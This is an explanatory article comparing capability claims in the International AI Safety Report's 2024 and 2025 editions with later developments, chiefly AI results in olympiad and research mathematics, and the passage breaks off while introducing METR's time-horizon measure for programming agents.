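# How the International AI Safety Report's Capability Judgments Compare with Later AI Developments

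## What the reports are and how their claims can be scored

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and how to manage them. Independent experts write it, mainly for policymakers, with advice from a panel of nominees from about 30 countries. Each edition so far has come out shortly before an international AI summit.

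Every edition covers capabilities before risks, since the risks depend on what AI systems can do. A ministry that believes AI cannot finish a multi-day programming project unaided will prepare for different things than one that believes it can. Enough time has passed to compare the capability statements in the interim report of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025 with what AI systems had done by December 2026. The statements differ in kind and very few are predictions, so comparing them fairly takes some preparation.

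### Who commissioned the reports and who writes them

The series began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement dated 2 November, the countries at the summit agreed to support a report on the most advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. Under the statement, the report would summarise the best existing research, produce no new material and make no policy recommendations. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published climate science for governments, as the inspiration.

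The International AI Safety Report is required to summarise existing research and does not include its own tests of AI systems, so it generally cannot report on an ability until somebody else has measured it and published the result.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the working rules, which date from February 2024. The chair appoints the writers and has the last word on the content, including its wording. Each country present at Bletchley nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as does the United Nations. The European Union and, later, the OECD also have nominees. The panel meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, so no country holds a veto. A member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote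 or an appendix. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has hosted the secretariat, but the writers keep full discretion over the text. Companies and civil society groups also review drafts. Reviewers of the 2025 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The rules also require reports to state clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge where and why they disagree, which is why the phrase "most experts agree" recurs in the capability chapters. The rules don't prescribe a survey or vote to establish agreement, so the phrase records the judgment of the chair and the writers after review.

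The number of contributing experts has grown from 75 for the interim report (Bengio, 2024, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*) to 96 for the first full edition (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) and more than 100 for the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first two publications, but the 2026 edition does not list it among the nominating countries.

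| | Interim report | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 17 May 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Evidence considered | No cut-off given in the introduction | Published before 5 December 2024 | Published before December 2025 |
| Summit | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | India, 2026 |

The second publication was planned for the last quarter of 2024 but came out about a month late. Since October 2025, the team has also issued short Key Updates between full editions.

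### The basic terms

All the reports cover general-purpose AI. A model counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. The tasks may all lie within one field, so AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, qualifies. This standard is much lower than the one for "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a future AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work. A model is the trained core, such as GPT-4, and a system is the product that developers build around it, such as ChatGPT.

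The reports focus on the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of their time, and these are quickly replaced. In May 2024 the examples were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. Eight months later they were GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A claim about "current general-purpose AI" therefore applies to the most advanced systems when that edition was written, even if the claim gives no date.

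Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training a notable model in 2010 took about 10^15 FLOP on average. By 2023, the largest model with a publicly reported figure, Inflection-2, took 10^25 FLOP, ten billion times as many. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs have since passed 10^26 FLOP.

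Inference is running the trained model to get an output. It also uses computing power, which most developers treated chiefly as a running cost until 2024. Reasoning models changed that by spending more computation on each question to solve harder ones. They write out a long series of intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example.

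A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems. GPQA Diamond contains multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without a doctorate in the field fail even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024, and o1-preview reached 70% that September, matching specialists. Benchmark results are useful for checking old claims because they are easy to date. But they are a proxy for ability, since the questions may have been in a model's training data and a high score may not carry over to ordinary work.

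An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps with little human involvement, for example by running code, browsing websites or editing files. Developers usually build one by adding software, called "scaffolding", around a model. One common measure of agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In late 2025, the best agents had a time horizon on software tasks of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 25 minutes at 80%.

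### Four kinds of claim

Statements about capability in the reports fall into four groups, and each can go wrong in its own way.

Limit claims state that AI cannot do something at present. In the interim report, Bengio introduces a short list of tasks that most experts agree AI is "currently not capable" of. Limit claims are not forecasts, so one can be true on the day of publication and false a few months later through no error in the report. But readers consult such lists for a year or more, and can easily mistake a claim about what AI cannot do now for a prediction about what it will not do soon.

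Statements that evidence is lacking look similar, but they describe the research literature. For example, the interim report's summary of hacking risks finds "not yet any substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. This would be true if researchers had tested AI systems thoroughly and found them weak, but also if hardly anybody had tested them. The summary sometimes indicates which is the case. On biological weapons, it adds that researchers have "scarcely" assessed future large-scale threats. A published study or documented incident can make such a statement out of date, but may come well after AI systems gain the ability.

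Numerical projections give figures that depend on a trend continuing. The best known is that by the end of 2026 developers will train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, if "recent trends continue". This projection uses an estimate that training compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, and three years of that give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, inside the range. The 2025 edition projects "roughly 100x" for the same date and 10,000 times by 2030. Since the figure follows almost mechanically from the growth rate, the main question is whether that growth continued.

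Other claims are open ranges. The interim report says experts variously support the possibility that capabilities will advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". The 2025 edition keeps this wording. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replace it with four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and call all four plausible. A range this wide excludes almost nothing, so no outcome could have contradicted it. It can still be more or less useful to a reader, and it can be scored by attaching probabilities, which is covered with the forecasts of compute and pace.

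The reports almost never state that a development is unlikely, which is the main obstacle to scoring them. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, that counts against the forecast. The reports mostly describe the present, note missing evidence, extend trend lines and list every possible speed of progress, so most of their judgments cannot be scored as failed predictions.

The exceptions mostly concern the resources that go into AI. The 2025 edition judges it "more likely" that the current pace of scaling will become infeasible after the 2020s, because of shortages of data, chips, money and power. It also expects that energy will probably not hold back compute before the end of the decade. It is too early to score either judgment. The interim report's highlights mention the view that a slowdown is "by far most likely", but they attribute it to "some experts" and give the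 opposite view, that extremely rapid progress is possible or likely, in the same sentence. That sentence claims only that experts were divided, which was true, so it should not be scored as a failed forecast.

### The agreed limits of May 2024 and January 2025

The most authoritative claims about the limits of AI are in two short lists that open with "most experts agree". Both appear in the "key information" boxes at the start of the chapters on current capabilities, where a busy official would look first.

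| Task that AI could not do | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 edition, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Household robotics | Listed ("household tasks") | Listed ("household work") |
| Avoiding false statements | Listed ("reliably") | Listed ("consistently") |
| Entirely novel complex ideas | Listed | Dropped |
| Long independent projects, such as multi-day programming or research | Absent | Added |

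Two items stayed almost word for word, while multi-day projects replaced the third, "entirely novel complex ideas". Both lists introduce their tasks with "including", so they are samples. An item's removal from the second list therefore doesn't prove that the experts now thought AI could do it, and the absence of multi-day projects from the first certainly doesn't suggest that AI could do them in May 2024. The 2026 edition supports this caution, because its list of things AI cannot do has a narrower but clearly related version of the dropped item, maths and science problems that need "novel insight" or long chains of combined reasoning. It also keeps multi-day projects, robotics and avoiding false statements, and adds performing equally well in languages with little presence online.

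The companion lists of what AI *can* do also changed within eight months. In May 2024, most experts agreed that AI could write short programs and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. By January 2025, those entries had become small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks and textbook problems up to graduate level.

### The scoring rules

Scoring each claim means asking whether it was true at the evidence cut-off, whether and when a later result made it out of date, and whether a reader of the report would have been prepared for what followed.

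**Truth at the cut-off.** This test compares a claim with what was public by the date after which the report included no new evidence. That date is 5 December 2024 for the 2025 edition; for the interim report, the publication date has to be used instead. The restriction to public evidence matters because the 2025 edition's chapter on current capabilities covers systems that anyone could use at the time, and Bengio notes elsewhere in the edition that companies share little about their models before wide release. A stronger model inside a laboratory therefore does not make a limit claim false, though it does mean the claim will become false sooner.

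Limit claims are also hard to score because nobody observes a capability directly. Researchers infer what a model can do from what it does under particular instructions, and better instructions can change the answer. For example, users found that several models already released reasoned better when told to think step by step. An old limit claim may therefore have been false when written, even though nobody could have known it then. Such a claim counts as true on the evidence available at the time.

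A claim is **overtaken** when a later public result makes it false. How strong that result must be depends on the wording. If the claim is that AI cannot develop an entirely novel complex idea, one clear case refutes it. Refuting the claim that AI cannot *reliably* avoid false statements takes a very low error rate across the questions people actually ask, not just a thousand correct answers. "Independently executing long projects" falls somewhere between. A single finished project shows that it is possible, but a reader deciding whether to depend on AI also wants to know how often it works and how much a person had to help. "Useful", in the entry on robots, is vaguer still. Where reasonable people could set the bar in different places, it helps to have the dates for both the lower and the higher bar.

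The lifespan of a claim then has a simple definition:

lifespan = date overtaken − date published

If a result on 17 November 2024 made a statement in the interim report false, the statement would have a lifespan of 184 days. The lifespan is negative if the result came before publication. The 2025 edition was published 55 days after its cut-off, so a claim that was true at the cut-off but made false by a result announced on 20 December 2024 would have a lifespan of −40 days. This was a practical problem for the 2025 edition, to which Bengio added a late note about o3, a new OpenAI model.

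For claims that still hold, we know only the minimum time they will have lasted. As of 5 December 2026, that minimum is 932 days for the interim report and 675 days for the 2025 edition. Averaging only the claims that no longer hold will make the reports seem to go out of date faster than they do.

The third question is how well an edition prepared its readers for later developments. This has to be judged on the whole edition, because a limit often appears in one place and a warning in another. The 2025 edition says that AI cannot carry out multi-day projects, but the same box describes rapid progress on tests of coding and research tasks and large investments in agents. Someone who read all of it would have been less surprised by better agents than someone who copied only the list of limits into a briefing. This question requires more judgment than the other two, and people can disagree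 about the answer, but it matters most for policy. It also adds information that the dates alone don't provide. A claim that was soon outdated may have come with a clear warning that it would not last, while a claim that has held for two and a half years may have held by luck or because it was too vague to be proved wrong.

### Hindsight and selection

Anyone who scores these reports in December 2026 knows what happened after they were published, and that knowledge distorts the scoring. For example, listing "slowly" among the possibilities in May 2024 was less foolish than it now looks after two years of fast progress. Researchers then disagreed about whether larger models had improved at all on problems such as causal reasoning, and limited supplies of training text, chips and electricity all looked as if they might slow progress. The remedy is to judge each claim by the evidence available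 at its cut-off date, and to check whether anything published by then pointed to the events that later came as a surprise. If almost nobody expected an event, a report's failure to foresee it is mostly evidence of how hard the subject is to predict, and only weak evidence about the report's judgment.

The other danger is selection bias. The editions contain hundreds of statements about capability, and it would be easy to pick a dozen that aged badly and call them typical. Scoring complete lists reduces this risk. The two boxes of agreed limits hold six entries on four distinct tasks, and all six are scored, including those where nothing happened later. Statements that credited AI with too much, which a search for limits that AI later passed would miss, are scored too.

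The choice of which claims to score can also make the reports look more accurate than they are. Open ranges cannot turn out wrong and conditional projections seldom do, so counting them as successes would give any sufficiently cautious document a good record. They should be scored separately from the limit claims, mainly on whether they told readers more than that the future is uncertain.

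## Mathematics from textbook exercises to open problems

These scoring rules are easiest to apply to mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong and both early editions gave figures. In spring 2024 the best models could solve textbook exercises. By November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

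### What the two editions claimed

The interim report uses scores on the MATH benchmark to illustrate AI's progress on textbook mathematics. The benchmark's problems range from primary-school exercises to questions that challenge winners of international contests. AI systems scored around 5% when the benchmark came out in 2021. Two years later GPT-4 reached 42.5%, and other researchers then nearly doubled the same model's score to 84.3% with added methods, close to the score of expert human testers.

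The report said that AI could not develop "entirely novel complex ideas". The box containing this claim does not define the phrase, and the report gives little support for the claim. A passage on forecasting cites one source for the view that models have only a limited ability to synthesise entirely new concepts. Elsewhere in the chapter, Bengio reports a "general consensus" that AI falls short of human-level reasoning. He also mentions theoretical results suggesting that the Transformer, the design behind most current models, cannot chain together arbitrary pieces of reasoning. He adds that nobody knew how much this mattered in practice.

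The 2025 edition extended the entry on textbook problems to graduate level. In it, Bengio reports that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, level with an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. On a qualifying exam for the Olympiad, o1 scored 83% and GPT-4o 13%. The late note on o3 adds a chart showing o3 well ahead of earlier models on still harder tests, including FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

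The 2025 edition acknowledged that AI could do olympiad mathematics, though it is commonly believed to have doubted this. In the chapter on future capabilities, Bengio notes that language models, or systems built with them, had already reached medal level at the mathematics and computer science olympiads. He uses this as evidence that the models were doing more than repeating memorised solutions.

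The doubts in that edition concern much easier material. Researchers had taken primary-school word problems and inserted sentences that were obviously irrelevant, and the accuracy of a preview version of o1 fell by 17.5%. Two studies also looked at what happens as a problem needs more steps. If a model gets each step wrong with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, it finishes n steps without a mistake with probability

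(1 − p)^n

With a 2% error rate per step, a model has an 82% chance of getting ten steps right, but only a 13% chance of getting a hundred right. The studies found that errors grew faster than this. Bengio wrote that the findings suggest that AI "cannot be relied upon for complex problems", and reported that experts disagreed over whether the models reasoned at all. On that evidence, a correct proof with thousands of steps seemed a long way off.

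### From silver to full marks at the olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants under 20 attempt six problems, worth seven points each, over two days. The problems are new each year, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training, and in that respect the Olympiad is a better test than MATH. Contestants have to write out proofs, and graders mark the reasoning.

In July 2024, two months after the interim report, Google DeepMind's system solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems under generous conditions, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems by hand into a formal language, and the system answered with formal proofs that a computer could check. It also needed two to three days, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, while contestants have nine hours. This is the medal-level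 mathematics result in the 2025 edition.

A year later Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on the sixth, according to Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports that this time they used general-purpose reasoning models. The models worked in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, confirmed Google's score. Google quotes him in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn as saying that graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". About a tenth of the human contestants won gold, and five had full marks.

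Dolinar told Scientific American, in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether people had helped. Alex Wilkins (2025) reported in *AIs score top marks in mathematics* that mathematicians were also worried about this lack of transparency. The graders could still judge the proofs, which were good, but the cost remained uncertain, as did how often such a model would succeed on a second attempt.

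The conditions were clearer at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, where contestants sat the exams on 15 and 16 July (Australian Maths Trust, *Australia's brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai*, 2026). Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. AFP reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human intervention and that the organisers graded the answers. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that all four scored 42 out of 42. His test was informal, but it suggests that full marks had become ordinary for the best models.

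Experts disagreed about whether success at olympiad problems meant that AI would soon be useful in research. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed out in 2025 that he had arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal and been in no position to help the research mathematicians there. An olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two, while a research problem may take years and may have no solution within reach. Another expert told Reuters, in *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, that AI was less than a year from helping to solve open research problems, and it did so ten months later.

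### How a computer checks a proof

Open problems have no answer key, and a model can write a long, confident argument with a mistake on page 60. In 2026 mathematicians dealt with this mainly through Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this checking step by step. Most authors build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

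A claim that a proof has been "checked in Lean" can still mislead. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard lists four questions to ask first: whether the Lean statement matches the theorem that people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof could be exploiting a bug in the kernel.

The first question is harder than it sounds. Buzzard gives the example of a line of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement and would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof of it can then show nothing. Some theorems also require many definitions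 just to state. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, the essential definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

Checking each step also makes long arguments more reliable. A model with a 2% error rate per step has only a 13% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. If a checker rejects each bad step immediately and the model can retry with the same odds, it needs about 102 attempts at individual steps, on average, to complete a correct proof. Real proofs are harder because a valid step may not help complete the proof, but checking helps explain why systems that made odd mistakes on primary-school problems could later produce very long, correct proofs.

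Developers don't always check all the mathematics their models produce. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena counts around 38 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error. Buzzard saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but many were still outstanding in mid-November.

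### Problems nobody had solved

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI resolved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

The Navier–Stokes problem is much more famous. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and the question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution that shows blowup in a fluid under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), an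 article in Live Science, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours.

Before this, two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed a promising approach to blowup. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained how it works when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used it for several related equations. The approach starts with a simple flow and adds a tiny ripple with a much shorter wavelength in one small region. The larger flow makes the ripple grow exponentially until it dominates the motion there. That ripple then makes a still finer one grow in the same way, and so on, with the rounds coming faster and faster until the flow blows up. The ripples hardly affect the larger flow around them, which keeps the calculation manageable.

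A flow built in this way does not quite obey the equations, so an outside force has to make up the difference. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this only with a rough force, but Alpöge and Buckmaster managed it with a smooth one, using what Tao calls significant AI input. Tao called this advance "a remarkable achievement". In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes both results as heavily AI-assisted.

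On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes thin out as numbers get larger, and a standard formula, written li(x), estimates how many there are up to any number x. Riemann found that the errors in such estimates depend on the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. His hypothesis was that all of these points, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. Andreas Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. In one standard form, where π(x) is the true count and x is at least 2,657,

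|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π

(The π on the right is the usual 3.14159.) For x equal to one trillion, the true count is about 37.6 billion, and the bound puts the estimate within about 1.1 million of it. Computers had already counted the primes that far, and the proof extends the guarantee to every larger number.

Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct and passes all four of Buzzard's tests. The first test was unusually easy because experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. For the last test, the communities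 ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he separately compiled all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

Only 100 days earlier, Joseph Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem. His headline would have been an accurate claim about what the AI could not do, and it stayed accurate until November.

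### New ideas or recombinations?

These ideas are clearly complex, but people disagree about whether they are the "entirely novel complex ideas" of the interim report, and about who deserves credit for any novelty.

A sceptic can point out that the proofs rely heavily on earlier human work. OpenAI's September result came after years of human work on blowup. On Tao's first look, the Riemann proof draws on arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands programme, a large body of work that connects distant parts of number theory. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Leo Torres (2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On this view, the AI systems searched through an enormous number of human ideas and found a combination that worked.

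But combining ideas from distant fields is a large part of what mathematicians mean by a new idea. In March 2026, eight months before the proof, Tao said in an interview quoted by Williams that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are "pretty sure" a proof will need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas that nobody had linked before. So Tao counted the right kind of recombination as a breakthrough before anybody knew how the proof would go. Human proofs also borrow heavily. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rested on decades of other people's work, and nobody calls it unoriginal for that reason.

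The March remark doesn't settle the matter, since it was only a prediction about what a proof would need and could be wrong. Perhaps the tools had existed for years and the problem only needed someone patient enough to combine them. The Lean and Mathlib communities do refer to "the new ideas in this proof" and look forward to explanations of them. Williams is more cautious and thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

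The results also differ in how much the AI did on its own. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who notes that Alpöge, an expert number theorist, guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, while most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore stronger evidence about the depth of the mathematics, and the October papers are stronger evidence about the AI's independence. Neither shows an AI system choosing an important problem for itself and then solving it, but the interim report's claim didn't require that.

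The Navier–Stokes result is harder to assess because the parties disagree about where OpenAI's approach came from. Alpöge and Buckmaster released their results on the related equations just before OpenAI's announcement. This was far earlier than they had planned, which Tao attributes to "external events". According to the Live Science article, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work, which was unpublished at the time. OpenAI denies having seen it and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model that solved the problem.

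This resembles the old worry that a model may have seen a benchmark's answers before the test. If Buckmaster is right, people made a key choice and the result is weaker evidence of AI's originality. If OpenAI is right, its agents got from the published literature to a solution on their own. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes a wider debate over what people and machines each contributed. The Riemann proof does not depend on who is right about the credit.

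The last objection is that a person must be able to grasp an idea. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. A proof would have little direct effect on weather forecasting or engineering, where people already know how well their simulations work. Much of the value lies in methods others can reuse, and a proof nobody understands supplies few. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. The theorem still stands because the computer checked a valid proof of it, but readers of the written version may be studying a different argument.

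People have begun trying to understand how the Riemann proof works. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, which it does not yet prove. Three days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Most of the original was evidently unnecessary, though the shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

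The more useful reading of an "entirely" novel idea is one that solves an important problem in a way nobody had thought of before, and AI systems have passed that limit. The Riemann proof is the clearest case, even though an expert guided the work, because generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. On a stricter reading, an entirely novel idea owes nothing to earlier work. Hardly any human mathematics would qualify, and a limit that most people share tells a policymaker very little about AI.

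### How long the claims lasted

The claim about novel ideas was true on the public evidence of May 2024. By a lenient standard, it became outdated when a language model first resolved a well-known open problem, while a strict standard requires resolving the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which came 844 days after the claim, falls between these standards. The same results also made the 2026 edition's narrower claim about "novel insight" outdated.

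| Claim | Published | Overtaken | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI falls short of human-level reasoning (contest mathematics only) | 17 May 2024 | 19 July 2025, first olympiad gold score | 428 days |
| AI cannot develop "entirely novel complex ideas" (low bar) | 17 May 2024 | 20 May 2026, unit distance conjecture | 733 days |
| The same claim (high bar) | 17 May 2024 | 20 November 2026, Riemann hypothesis | 917 days |
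| AI fails at problems that need "novel insight" (low bar) | 3 February 2026 | 20 May 2026, unit distance conjecture | 106 days |
| The same claim (high bar) | 3 February 2026 | 20 November 2026, Riemann hypothesis | 290 days |

The score in the first row covers only the part of a broad statement about reasoning that the olympiad can test. A gold medal is a high standard for that part, since it places a model among the top tenth of very able students, but it doesn't show whether AI reasons as well as people do about everyday matters.

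The claims about what AI *could* do are still true, since a model that proves new theorems can also solve textbook problems, but they no longer describe the most that AI can do. The 2025 edition's list was modest even when it was published, because Bengio mentions medal-level olympiad results later in the same edition. An official who read only the box would have missed this stronger evidence. It is harder to say whether the warning that AI "cannot be relied upon for complex problems" is out of date. The warning no longer matters much when a checker like Lean covers the whole argument, but it still applies to written proofs that nobody has checked, as the three retracted papers show.

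Dropping the item on novel ideas from the 2025 list looks wise in hindsight, but it came 476 days before the unit distance result.

Few people outside the reports made better predictions. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Buzzard wrote, when introducing Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), that in 2024 he would probably not have believed a description of mathematical life in 2026.

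The 2025 edition did contain a useful hint, Bengio's note that training on AI-generated data can work very well where a computer can formally check the output, as in mathematics and programming. He contrasts these with medical research, where checking an idea may take months or years of experiments. The interim report's claim covered ideas in every field, but the later results that made it outdated all come from the field where ideas are easiest to check. Williams suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

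## Programming and multi-day projects

As in mathematics, a computer can check much of the work in programming, in this case by running the program against tests. But a long software project also requires planning, keeping track of earlier decisions, and recovering from mistakes over days or weeks. In January 2025, most experts agreed that AI could not yet do this on its own.

### The claim and the evidence behind it

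In May 2024, the interim International AI Safety Report listed "writing short computer programs" among the things AI could do. AI agents could carry out many simple tasks alone, but they were especially unreliable when a task had many steps, and in 2023 they had scored poorly on benchmarks of complex, economically useful work. The report also warned that this was changing fast. Over a few months, accuracy had improved 2.2-fold on a benchmark of general problem-solving and 7.1-fold on one of software engineering, compared with strong systems built on GPT-4. Such multiples can make a weak system look better than it is, since an agent that goes from solving 2% of tasks to 14% has improved sevenfold but still fails 86% of them. The gains were still reasonable evidence of the direction of progress, but the warning appeared in the chapter on risks, far from the list of AI's abilities and limits.

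The 2025 edition added "independently executing long projects, such as multi-day programming or research projects" to the things AI could not do. Hardly any of the evidence came from projects of that length. The best-known test, SWE-bench, uses real problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, but these are self-contained repairs, much smaller than a project. An agent receives a program's code and a description of a problem, then writes a change, and hidden tests check whether it works. Bengio reports that the top system's success rate on a high-quality subset of these problems rose from 22% in April 2024 to 45% in August.

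Another study tested agents on 77 tasks, from exploiting simple weaknesses in websites to training machine learning models. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed nearly 40% of them, about as many as people limited to 30 minutes per task. On seven harder tasks modelled on AI research, o1 made some progress on two but fully succeeded at none.

The experts were therefore extrapolating. Agents did well on tasks of low to medium complexity but failed as the number of steps grew, so the experts reasonably inferred that agents would fail at a week's work. The claim was true on the evidence public by 5 December 2024. The late note on o3 reported a much better SWE-bench score, but Bengio added that nothing was publicly known about how the model handled more open-ended tasks.

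### How METR measures a time horizon

SWE-bench scores don't measure how long a project an agent can handle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a measure of this in March 2025, two months after the 2025 edition. It has since revised the measure and tracks the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR times skilled people as they attempt a collection of software tasks. The original study had about 170 tasks, which take a person from two seconds to eight hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, according to emptysqua.re's review of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The ordinary average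 would be 2.5 hours, so the geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. They have no time limit and a generous allowance of computation, so they fail only by submitting a wrong answer. This produces a list of successes and failures for each agent, and METR fits a smooth curve through it. The curve gives the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that would take a person time t:

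p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

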